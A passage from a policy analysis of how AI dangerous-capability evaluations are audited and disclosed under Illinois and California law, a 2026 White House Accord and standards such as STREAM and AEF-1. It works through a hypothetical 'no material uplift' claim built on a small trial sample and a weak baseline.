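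Illinois requires audits and California has a way of approving auditors, but neither state has a settled method for the audit itself. Kalkar and colleagues note that many of the bills acknowledge the lack of standards and refer to existing guidance from governments, international bodies and academics. If no method is settled before 2028, the first Illinois auditors will have to choose their own tests of whether a risk assessment is sound, and two competent firms could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

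Annual audits will also lag behind releases. A company that releases a model every two months will release six between annual audits, and three between the six-monthly assessments in the federal bill. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined. This is scientifically sound, but with annual audits it would leave most models without a valid finding for most of their time on the market. Auditors could reduce the problem by checking the company's testing process each year and a random sample of its releases.

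### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement, on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers. A company monitors its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an independent external auditor or evaluator to do the same, and has a board committee oversee the whole arrangement. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method.

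CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards, which the auditors might be expected to check, in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by that date.

Each company will also choose its own auditor. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has already formed a partnership with the consultancy Accenture to build an evaluation practice. They worry that arrangements on the companies' terms will become normal before anyone has designed an alternative, and they recommend separating the party that pays from the party that evaluates. The Accord could still be useful if the auditors publish what they examined and which version, but none of its four layers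 requires them to.

### "No material uplift" under each set of rules

Suppose a developer announces that its new model gives "no material uplift". It compared the new model with its previous one, using 20 people in each group. Three people succeeded at a proxy task with the old model and five with the new one, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the announcement, the company doesn't say which version of the new model it tested.

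The sample is far too small to support the claim. Success rose from 15% to 25%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −15 to +35 percentage points. The comparison with the old model also hides how much AI raises success overall. If only 5% of people would succeed with the internet alone, the new model makes success five times as likely. STREAM warns about this "ratcheting", in which each model looks harmless compared with the last. Because the model version is missing, nobody can tell whether the result applies to the model on sale.

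| | Who would learn about the weak baseline | Who would learn about the small sample | Who would learn which version the company tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Readers, if the test were a benchmark | Readers, if the test were a benchmark | Readers |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Readers, probably | Readers, probably | Readers |
| EU Code of Practice | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission |
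| California's SB 53 | Possibly nobody | Possibly nobody | Readers would learn the model's name, but perhaps not the version |
| Illinois audits | The auditor, if it looked | The auditor, if it looked | The auditor, if it looked |
| White House Accord | The auditor, if it looked | The auditor, if it looked | The auditor, if it looked |

The first row concerns a trial with people, so a company could follow STREAM fully, report its benchmarks in full, and still describe the trial in one sentence. CONSORT would cover the number of participants and the confidence interval, but it was written for medicine and doesn't cover model versions or safeguards. Amazon's trial shows how uneven disclosure can be without a common standard. Its researchers published their group sizes and described their criteria as prespecified, but didn't name the model.

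AEF-1 applies only if the company lets an outside evaluator run or assess the trial. Even then, it requires enough detail for readers to interpret a result but does not specify an internet-only group. The announcement might count as misleading under SB 53, but the company could truthfully reply that it found no significant difference.

None of these rules defines "material". STREAM comes closest, because it requires a developer to state in advance which results would lead to a higher risk rating, or to admit that it didn't. If this developer had written that a rise of 20 percentage points compared with using the internet would be material, readers could see that its trial had neither measured that comparison nor ruled out a rise of that size.

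The right baseline also depends on the attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Readers would then know if a finding of no uplift applied only to a novice with a weekend to spare, and not to a trained team with a year. This would take almost no extra effort, and any of the standards could adopt it.

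Confident claims of "no material uplift" may become less common anyway. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The company warned that ruling out its next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible with existing tests. If so, standards that focus on exposing unsound claims of no uplift will more often have to deal with developers who say they can't tell.

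### Who has to compare estimates with events

None of these standards or laws clearly requires a developer to publish how its past estimates compare with what later happened, but several would produce material for such a comparison. The European code requires companies to monitor their models after release, report serious incidents, and update their risk assessments when they learn something important. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and New York requires this within 72 hours. AI 800-1 recommends that developers collect and respond to information about misuse. Kalkar and colleagues think verification should continue after release and draw on incidents and real-world use.

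Incident reports alone can't validate an uplift estimate. But reports of ordinary cybercrime are frequent enough that regulators could require a developer to explain a forecast that turned out wrong.

STREAM already requires developers to forecast how a model's performance will change within months of release, but not to report later whether those forecasts came true. An additional criterion could require each new report to include the previous report's forecasts alongside the results. The same rule could cover predictions about uplift trials that were still under way when the developer released the model. Readers would then have a record of which developers' estimates had been too low and by how much, and companies could publish it without disclosing any test questions.
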